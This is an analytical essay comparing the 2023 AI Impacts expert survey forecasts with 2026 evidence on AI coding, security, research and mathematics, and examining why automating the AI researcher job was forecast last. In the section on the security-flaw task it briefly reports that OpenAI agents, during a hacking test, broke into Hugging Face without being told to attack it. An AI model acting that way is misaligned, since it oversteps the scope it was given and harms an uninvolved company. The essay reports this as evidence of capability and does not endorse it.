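Horizons are much shorter if the model has to succeed 80% of the time. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the best 80% horizon on software tasks was 1.5 hours on 20 April 2026. The institute asked when a model would reach eight hours at that success rate. The median expert gave a 50% chance by 2030. The median superforecaster (someone with a strong forecasting record) gave 2028, and members of the public gave 2037.

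So anyone who thinks the website task requires reliable success could still say it hasn't been achieved. But the survey question is whether a leading lab could build such a system within a year, and the lab could design it for websites alone. That makes the standard easier to meet than METR's numbers for general models suggest.

Two other kinds of evidence on coding are weaker than they look:

- SWE-bench Verified, a popular test of whether models can fix real software problems, has turned out to be unreliable. As The Decoder reports in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, found that models had seen some of the problems in training. It also audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions.
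- Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its Claude models wrote over 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The company reports this figure about itself, and the percentage alone doesn't show how much help people gave along the way.

Much of the evidence on the security-flaw task comes from attacks. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being told to attack it, according to METR's August 2026 investigation. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI classifies its newest flagship, GPT-6 Astra, as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability, based on its own assessment.

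The survey's task also requires a patch, which neither of these sources tests directly. But the fix for a known flaw is often only a few lines long, and the machine may pick any flaw in any open-source project with over 100,000 users. A system that can break into a real company's computers should be able to make one such repair, so it would be surprising if AI still could not do this task.

### Research tasks

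Grace and colleagues present the fine-tuning task as an example of AI-driven AI progress, but its standard is low, since any improvement on the chosen benchmark is enough.

Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) tested something much harder in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two projects aimed at NeurIPS. The projects were unpublished, so the answers presumably weren't in the agents' training data. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original researchers rejected both results. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the outcome was similar.

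Agents that can do all the engineering for a research project should be able to fine-tune a model, so AI very probably meets that standard.

Replication is harder to judge. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do, under human direction, well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Many replications would be tasks of that kind. But OpenAI measured its own system, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) reports that people had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. The successes that needed this help would not meet the survey's condition.

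Some of the successes needed no help, though, so the answer depends on which paper the machine gets. If the original researchers have published their code, replication may take little more than rerunning it and checking the numbers. Otherwise, the machine has to rebuild the experiment from a description that may leave out important details. The survey's wording covers both cases, so someone who thinks one easy replication is enough could say that AI met the standard years ahead of the forecast, while someone who wants a system that can handle most conference papers could say it hasn't yet.

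The test by Kirgis and colleagues most closely matches the survey's new-study task, since in both a person supplies the question and the machine does the rest. Its result counts against the agents but isn't decisive, because it covers only two projects, and the researchers who did the original work may be stricter than conference reviewers or may prefer their own approach. Anthropic and OpenAI have also released stronger models since July.

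The companies' own figures suggest the opposite. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic says that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. That is a large rise for six months, but Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and people supervise the work that Claude leads. A supervised project doesn't meet the survey's standard if the supervisor gives any input after the start.

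OpenAI adds in *Research acceleration* that people still set its research priorities. This matters more for the job of AI researcher than for the new-study task, where a person chooses the question anyway.

Respondents expected solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics to come last, and this may turn out to be their least accurate forecast. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The same model is behind the company's September claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, the subject of a Millennium Prize problem. Many of the manuscripts include proofs that a computer can check, but OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*. If mathematicians confirm that the model has solved one of the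 listed problems without human help, the task will have become feasible about 24 years before the forecast date of 2050.

### How far off were the forecasts?

Respondents gave AI a 50% chance of being able to build the payment website by 2028, so they also gave it some chance of being able to by 2026. Knowing how likely they thought each task was by now helps us judge whether they underestimated the pace of progress.

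Grace and colleagues don't publish those probabilities, but the exponential formula from the example with Ana, Ben and Chloe gives a rough estimate. For the two forecasts where it can be checked, the formula gives an 11% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 10% chance of FAOL by 2037. The published figure is 10% for both.

For October 2026, three years after the survey, the formula gives these chances of each task being feasible:

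| Task | Years until a 50% chance | Estimated chance within three years |
|---|---|---|
| Payment website | 5 or fewer | 34% or more |
| Fine-tuned language model | 5 or fewer | 34% or more |
| Security flaw | About 7 to 10 | 19% to 26% |
| Replication | 12 | 16% |
| New study | 19 | 10% |

None of these successes is very surprising by itself, since events with a one-in-three chance happen often, but three together are more surprising. If the first three tasks were unrelated, the chance of AI managing all of them by now would be only 2% or 3%. If AI always became able to do all three at the same time, the chance would be about the same as for the security flaw alone, or roughly one in four or five. The tasks are closely related, because a model that is good at one kind of programming tends to be good at others, so the true chance is probably somewhere between these estimates.

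This is moderate evidence that respondents in 2023 underestimated how quickly AI would learn to build software. If AI can already replicate papers too, the evidence is stronger.

In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute reports a similar finding for a different group of experts. It concludes that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

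### Most of the 2016 dates later moved back

Some of the 2016 forecasts seemed too early to later respondents. Grace and colleagues compared forecasts for 18 of the 2016 tasks with those from later waves and found that respondents in 2022 and 2023 gave later dates for 15 of them and earlier dates for three.

The journal paper doesn't list the 18 tasks it compares. They are probably the 18 that Grace and colleagues plotted in the 2016 paper, which don't include the Python task. If so, the three that moved earlier were almost certainly these:

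| Task | 50% year in 2016 | 50% year in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Write a bestselling novel or story | 2049 | About 2030 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | 2033 or earlier |
| Prove new theorems that top journals would publish | 2059 | 2045 |

These were the three most distant tasks in the 2016 paper's chart, so respondents moved the most distant tasks closer and most of the nearer ones further away. The jobs followed a similar pattern, with only the most distant one, AI researcher, moving closer.

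The count of 15 makes the 2016 respondents look worse than they were, because some of the dates had to become later. In 2016, respondents expected AI to win the World Series of Poker and beat the best Angry Birds players by about 2020, and to fold laundry and beat the best Starcraft players by about 2022. A forecast made in October 2023 can't give a 50% year before 2023, so these four dates had to move later even if machines had already done the tasks. Another four of the 18 tasks had 2016 forecasts of 2024, so respondents in 2023 had very little room to give an earlier date.

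This doesn't explain the other delays. For example, respondents in 2016 expected a machine to beat the fastest human runners in a five-kilometre city race by 2028, and respondents in later waves gave later dates. But this only shows that the newer respondents disagreed with the older ones. Scoring the forecasts fairly would require an independent check of what machines could do in each year.

The direction changed between 2022 and 2023, when respondents gave earlier dates for 21 of the 32 repeated tasks and later dates for 11. The average date moved one year earlier, and because more than a year had passed between the waves, the average wait fell by over two years. For the Python task, the estimated wait under the fixed-probabilities framing fell by about 2.5 years, although this could be chance (p = 0.08).

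### What this means for the two jobs

AI could build a payment site before it can fully automate programming, because programmers also decide what to build, work with old systems and maintain the software.

MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) provides some evidence of this gap in practice. It reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI increased programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but the number of software releases by only 30%, with no matching increase in downloads. Something other than writing code seems to limit how much useful software people produce. However, the study measures people working with AI, while the survey's questions are about machines working alone.

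Respondents forecast that AI could carry out a new AI research study by 2042, at least 11 years before their forecasts for automating the job of AI researcher (2053 to 2116).

How far the job date should move if AI has done several tasks earlier than forecast depends on why respondents got the tasks wrong. If they underestimated the speed of AI progress in general, and every wait should be half as long, the date for AI researcher would fall between about 2038 and 2070. If they underestimated only how quickly AI would learn to write and test code, and judged the rest of the job correctly, the date might hardly move, because machines can't do the whole job until they can do the part that takes longest to automate.

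Accuracy on short-term questions doesn't show which of these is right. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares people in a different survey who expected HLMI by 2030 with people who expected it later. The two groups predicted 2025 progress about equally well. The group with later dates did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Respondents seem to change their job forecasts when they see fast progress. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when ChatGPT came out, the forecast for the average task moved one year earlier, while the forecast for the job of AI researcher moved about 25 years earlier. If respondents reacted similarly to the progress since 2023, they would expect the job to be automated much sooner. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, far earlier than any date in the survey's aggregate forecast.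 But OpenAI has an interest in appearing close to that goal, and its automated researcher may not have to do everything that the survey's definition of the job requires.

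## Why did AI researcher come out last?

Respondents probably put AI researcher last of the four jobs because they think research in general is hard for machines, and because the list had few other hard jobs on it. These reasons don't explain why they gave machines an even chance of doing every task by 2047, but didn't give them an even chance of doing an AI researcher's job until at least 2053. In the journal paper, Grace and colleagues say they "do not know what accounts for" the larger gap between HLMI and FAOL. The published answers rule out a few explanations and weaken several others.

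### One job, later than every task

Let T(i) be the first year in which machines can do task i better and more cheaply than people. Then:

- date for a job = the latest T(i) among the tasks in that job
- date for HLMI = the latest T(i) among all tasks

HLMI means machines can do every task, including all of an AI researcher's, so the job must be fully automatable by the time HLMI arrives. The same is true of every other job, so FAOL can't come after HLMI either.

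A consistent respondent would consider automating the AI researcher job at least as likely as HLMI by any given year. If all respondents were consistent, their average forecast would put the 50% year for AI researcher no later than 2047.

An explanation that applies only to the respondents' own job can't be the whole answer, because surgeon has the same problem. In 2016, the 50% year for surgeon (2053) came before the one for HLMI (2061). By 2023, respondents had moved HLMI 14 years earlier, to 2047, and surgeon to after 2053.

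The forecast for solving a famous open problem in mathematics (2050) is also slightly later than the one for HLMI, but the two don't necessarily contradict each other. Human mathematicians haven't solved these problems either, so machines could be better than people at working on them and still take years to solve one.

In 2022, different people gave the two dates, so no individual has to have been inconsistent. The 2023 numbers are consistent with the same arrangement, since the answers about HLMI and FAOL add up to 2,488, fewer than the number of participants. Grace and colleagues also report asking most participants in the 2016 wave about HLMI and a subset about full automation.

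Because AI Impacts assigned people to the two groups at random, the groups should have had similar views about AI. A gap of several decades between groups this large must come from the questions they were asked.

### What the raw answers rule out

Adamczewski gives the numbers that people entered in 2023, before any curve fitting:

| Raw answers, 2023 | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Median years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | 5, 20, 50 | 40, 70, 100 |
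| Average chance within 10 years | 18.3% | 6.0% |
| Average chance within 20 years | 34.7% | 12.3% |
| Average chance at the last date offered | 54.6% (40 years) | 24.7% (50 years) |

The typical respondent in the fixed-probabilities framing thus put a 10% chance of FAOL twice as far away as a 50% chance of HLMI.

A few answers of "never" can't have created this gap, because they barely affect a median and the gap is just as clear in the fixed-years framing, where respondents couldn't enter "never". Curve fitting can't explain it either, because the gap is already present in the answers before fitting.

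The closest raw figures for AI researcher are the 2016 medians. Their conflict with HLMI was fairly small in the fixed-probabilities framing, where the 50% points were ten years apart. It was large in the fixed-years framing, where the median chance was 30% within 40 years for HLMI but only 10% within 50 years for AI researcher.

### Did respondents expect science to be disrupted?

Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption, so people who got the job questions could allow for wars or bans and give later dates.

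The raw averages allow a rough test. Suppose HLMI and FAOL are the same event and the instruction is the only thing separating the answers. Then, for any number of years t,

P(FAOL within t) ≥ P(no disruption within t) × P(HLMI within t, if there is no disruption)

The chance of no disruption can therefore be at most P(FAOL) divided by P(HLMI). This limit is 6.0/18.3, or 33%, for ten years and 12.3/34.7, or 35%, for twenty years. Respondents would have to think a major disruption of science was about 67% likely within ten years and expect hardly any further risk in the following decade.

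That seems very unlikely. In the same wave, AI Impacts asked 655 people how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similar disaster within 100 years. The mean answer was 14.4% and the median was 5%, according to the preprint by Grace and colleagues. Wars and bans would add to this, but surely not enough to reach two in three by 2033. Worries about disruption may explain a small part of the gap, but they can't explain why AI researcher came after surgeon, because the same people answered both questions without the instruction.

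### The jobs that people wrote in

Grace and colleagues sorted the 2023 answers to the write-in question using the job families in O*NET, a US database of occupations. Respondents named jobs from these five families most often as among the last to become fully automatable:

| Job family | Answers | Examples of jobs in the family |
|---|---|---|
| Computer and Mathematical | 91 | Software developer, mathematician, computer scientist |
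| Life, Physical, and Social Science | 77 | Biologist, physicist, economist |
| Healthcare Practitioners and Technical | 56 | Surgeon, nurse |
| Management | 49 | Chief executive |
| Arts, Design, Entertainment, Sports, and Media | 39 | Writer, athlete |

The 91 answers in the top row are only an upper limit on how many people named programmers, because that family also includes people who wrote "mathematician" or wrote "AI researcher" a second time. If all 774 people who answered the FAOL question also named a job, the whole family got about 12% of the answers. Even if many people left the question blank, its share can't be above 29%, because the five families have 312 answers between them. The share who named programmers must be smaller than that, and it could be close to zero.

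The answers suggest that respondents see research as hard to automate, whether or not it is their own field. Of the 312 answers, 168 fall in the two families that contain most researchers.

AI researcher's last place also depends heavily on the list having only four jobs. Among people whose answers fell into the top five job families, 221 named a job outside computing and mathematics. In 2016, respondents also gave much later dates for the jobs they wrote in than for AI researcher. If AI Impacts had put mathematician or chief executive on the list, AI researcher might well have come second or third from last.

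The answers to the write-in question are imperfect evidence, though. Respondents had just given a date for AI researcher, so some may have named a different job to avoid repeating themselves.

### Respondents think research is hard

The task forecasts fit this picture. Respondents in 2023 expected only six of the 39 tasks to take more than ten years, and five of the six involve science or mathematics:

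| Task | Years until a 50% chance |
|---|---|
| Work out the equations that govern a virtual world | 12 |
| Replicate a machine learning paper | 12 |
| Install the wiring in a new house | 17 |
| Run a machine learning study and write the paper | 19 |
| Prove new theorems that top journals would publish | 22 |
| Solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics | 27 |

Someone who thinks machines are 19 years away from producing one good paper will naturally expect AI researchers to be automated after truck drivers and retail salespeople. Automating the whole job should take longer than automating a paper, because the job also includes choosing questions and dropping projects that aren't working.

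The difficulty of AI research doesn't explain why respondents expected its automation to come after HLMI, however. HLMI requires machines to do every task, including choosing research questions and dropping projects, so the harder respondents think AI research is, the later they should put HLMI.

### Do AI researchers overrate their own job?

People know about parts of their own job that outsiders don't see. An AI researcher might remember spending three weeks finding out that two columns in a dataset had been swapped, but picture a surgeon's job as mostly cutting and stitching. If this explains the result, the late date for AI researcher is reasonable and the dates for other jobs are too early. Researchers may instead be flattering themselves by thinking that machines will replace everyone else first.

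The survey contains some evidence against the idea that respondents were flattering their own field. They expected machines to write a publishable machine learning paper three years before proving publishable theorems, so they didn't rate their own research as harder for machines than a mathematician's. With around 250 answers per task, the three-year gap could be chance, but these answers show no sign of bias towards their own field.

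AI Impacts also asked how much slower AI progress would have been over the past decade with only half as much of each of five inputs. Grace and colleagues report that respondents thought halving researcher effort or progress in algorithms would have mattered least, and halving the fall in computing costs would have mattered most. This counts against the idea that respondents put AI researcher last because they wanted to feel irreplaceable. The evidence is somewhat weak, though, because so many people answered exactly 0% or 100% that the team suspected some had misunderstood the question.

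Of the four jobs, only AI researcher got an earlier forecast date in 2023 than in 2016. If pride led researchers to put their own job last, that pride would need to have faded since 2016 to explain the change. Researchers could also have noticed machines taking over parts of their own work.

The idea that insiders see hidden work is harder to test, because AI Impacts has only asked AI researchers. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2017) offers some indirect support. Walsh asked 200 AI experts, 101 robotics experts and several hundred readers of a news website which of 70 occupations were at risk of automation within two decades. On average, the AI experts picked 31, the robotics experts 29 and the readers 36.5. People who knew the technology well were more cautious than outsiders. Knowing a job well could have a similar effect, but Walsh didn't compare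 people's views of their own work with their views of other people's.

### Do people have to automate everything else first?

AI researchers build the machines that replace other workers. The argument is that as long as there are jobs machines can't do, people still have AI research to do, so AI researcher must be one of the last jobs to be automated. Once machines can do AI research, they can quickly work out how to do the remaining jobs.

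If respondents reasoned like this, their dates for AI researcher and FAOL should be close together. In the 2016 wave they mostly weren't. Grace and colleagues give these forecasts by the region where respondents were undergraduates:

| Region | AI researcher | FAOL | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 80 years | 131 years | 51 years |
| North America | 124 years | 169 years | 45 years |
| Asia | 109 years | 104 years | −5 years |

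Only the respondents from Asia gave dates that fit, and their order is impossible.

Respondents also weren't confident that AI would quickly speed up technological progress. In 2023 the median respondent gave a 20% chance that progress would become dramatically faster within two years of HLMI, and an 80% chance within 30 years. The median chance that AI would be vastly better than people at all professions was 10% two years after HLMI and 60% after 30 years. Many respondents seem to expect a long period in which machines can do AI research but some other jobs still need people.

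The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, finds such a period absurd. If machines can do every task by 2047 but not every job until 2116, they would spend about two human generations doing AI research better and more cheaply than people while still being unable to do every job. This is a good objection to the forecasts, but it also suggests that respondents weren't thinking about automated AI research when they gave their dates.

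The argument also doesn't show that AI researcher has to come last. AI could become better than people at AI research while some other job was still too hard for machines, and human AI researchers wouldn't have automated that job either.

### Were they thinking about adoption or physical work?

In the preprint, Grace and colleagues mention two possible misunderstandings, based on their experience testing the questions. People may think of adoption when they read about occupations, even though the question excludes it. Or they may include physical work when they think about occupations but not tasks. The journal version leaves out both and says more generally that respondents may see HLMI and FAOL as less closely connected than the team does.

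The adoption mistake is easy to make. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* makes it when describing FAOL, but language models drafted most of that review, so it is weak evidence of how people read the question. thezvi similarly suggests that respondents may expect society to bar AI from at least one job. If adoption counted, a single protected job would delay FAOL forever.

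Delays in adoption are a poor explanation for why AI researcher came last. Truck drivers and surgeons work under licences and safety rules, and patients may insist on a human surgeon. An AI company needs no permission to let its own software run experiments and has a strong incentive to do so. If respondents had been forecasting adoption, AI researcher should have come early.

Physical work also fails to explain the late date for AI researcher. If respondents asked about HLMI thought only of mental tasks, their date should still cover AI research, which is done almost entirely at a computer. The three jobs with more physical work all got earlier dates than AI researcher.

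It also doesn't explain the FAOL date very well. The physical task with the latest predicted date was wiring a house, which respondents expected by 2040, seven years before HLMI. None of the job families for manual trades, such as construction or repair, made the top five in the write-in answers, so each had at most 39 answers, though together they could have had more.

### Does going through jobs one by one change the answer?

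People who gave a date for FAOL had just thought about four particular jobs and then tried to think of one of the hardest. People who got the HLMI question had done neither, and some of them may have pictured a generally very capable machine without checking whether it could handle the hardest tasks.

Walsh's survey is a useful comparison because participants considered 70 occupations before answering the question about HLMI. Walsh also defined HLMI in terms of jobs, as a computer that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median date for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2061 among AI experts and 2065 among robotics experts. Grace and colleagues give 2057 as the comparable figure from their 2016 survey, but the raw median for FAOL was much later, at 2106.

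So thinking about many jobs and reading a definition that mentions professions isn't enough to produce a date in the next century. But Walsh set a much lower standard than AI Impacts, which should have made the dates earlier. If going through the jobs made them later, the two effects could have roughly cancelled out.

Experts gave nearly the same date for "most professions, as well as a typical person" as for "every task, better and more cheaply", even though the first is far easier. Another possible explanation is that people pay little attention to the exact definition and give a date for something like "human-level AI". In that case, the HLMI date is too early for what AI Impacts asked about, and respondents took the question more literally when it named a particular job. This would explain why both surgeon and AI researcher came after HLMI.

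An estimate based on the speed of past progress supports the same conclusion. AI Impacts asked some respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it. Someone who had worked in an area for five years and thought it had covered a fifth of the distance would need another 20 years at the same speed. Grace and colleagues report a median projection of 19 years in 2023, compared with 24 years for HLMI and 93 for FAOL. Human-level performance in a single area is again much easier than in every task, so the five-year gap between this projection and HLMI is surprisingly small if respondents took "every task" seriously.

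thezvi draws the opposite conclusion: the 2047 date is roughly what researchers think, and the 2116 date means little except when compared with answers to similar questions. The progress estimate can support this view too, since it is so much closer to HLMI than to FAOL. The published answers don't settle which date is nearer to what respondents would say after thinking about both.

A reader commented on the blog post that the inconsistent answers suggest respondents didn't take the survey seriously. Haste probably contributes to the inconsistency, since people had only seconds for each number. But carelessness alone should make answers noisier, not shift them in one direction, and FAOL was forecast more than sixty years later than HLMI in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys.

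It is less clear whether naming a hard job makes people give a later date for FAOL. The raw medians for the write-in job and FAOL were only ten years apart in 2016, so people may have copied the number they had just entered, but the two dates should be close even if they didn't. The write-in question can't explain the date for AI researcher, because people answered that question earlier in the questionnaire.

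The order of the grid might have affected the answers for AI researcher, which was in the bottom row in 2022. A respondent who had already entered 30 years for surgeon, and who thought research was harder to automate, had to enter more than 30 for AI researcher to be consistent. The same person might have entered 25 years if AI researcher had come first.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

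AI Impacts could test most of the remaining explanations by changing one part of the survey at a time. It could randomly vary three things:

- whether the question is about every task or every occupation
- whether respondents first go through particular jobs
- whether they read the instruction that science continues without disruption

This gives eight versions of the survey. If the 2,488 people who answered about HLMI or FAOL in 2023 were split evenly among them, each comparison would have about 1,244 people on either side. If everyone gave a probability for 20 years ahead, the 95% margin of error for each difference would be at most about four percentage points. The gap between HLMI and FAOL at 20 years was 22 points, so the experiment could detect a cause responsible for as little as about a fifth of it.

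The most useful addition for AI researcher would be a question about when machines will be able to do every task in an AI researcher's job. Half the respondents would get this version and half the existing one. If the two groups' dates matched, the word "occupation" would not be the problem, and AI Impacts could look more closely at how people understand HLMI. Randomizing the order of the four jobs would show whether the job in the bottom row gets later dates.

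Testing the own-job explanation would require surveying people in other professions. For example, AI Impacts could ask surgeons and AI researchers about both jobs. If people see more hidden work in their own job, each group should give a later date for its own job than the other group does. A general difference in optimism about AI couldn't produce this pattern, because the more optimistic group would give earlier dates for both jobs.

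Half of the surgeons could first read a detailed account of an AI researcher's ordinary week, to distinguish hidden work from flattery. If they then gave later dates for AI research than the other half did, hidden work would be at least part of the reason AI researcher came out last.
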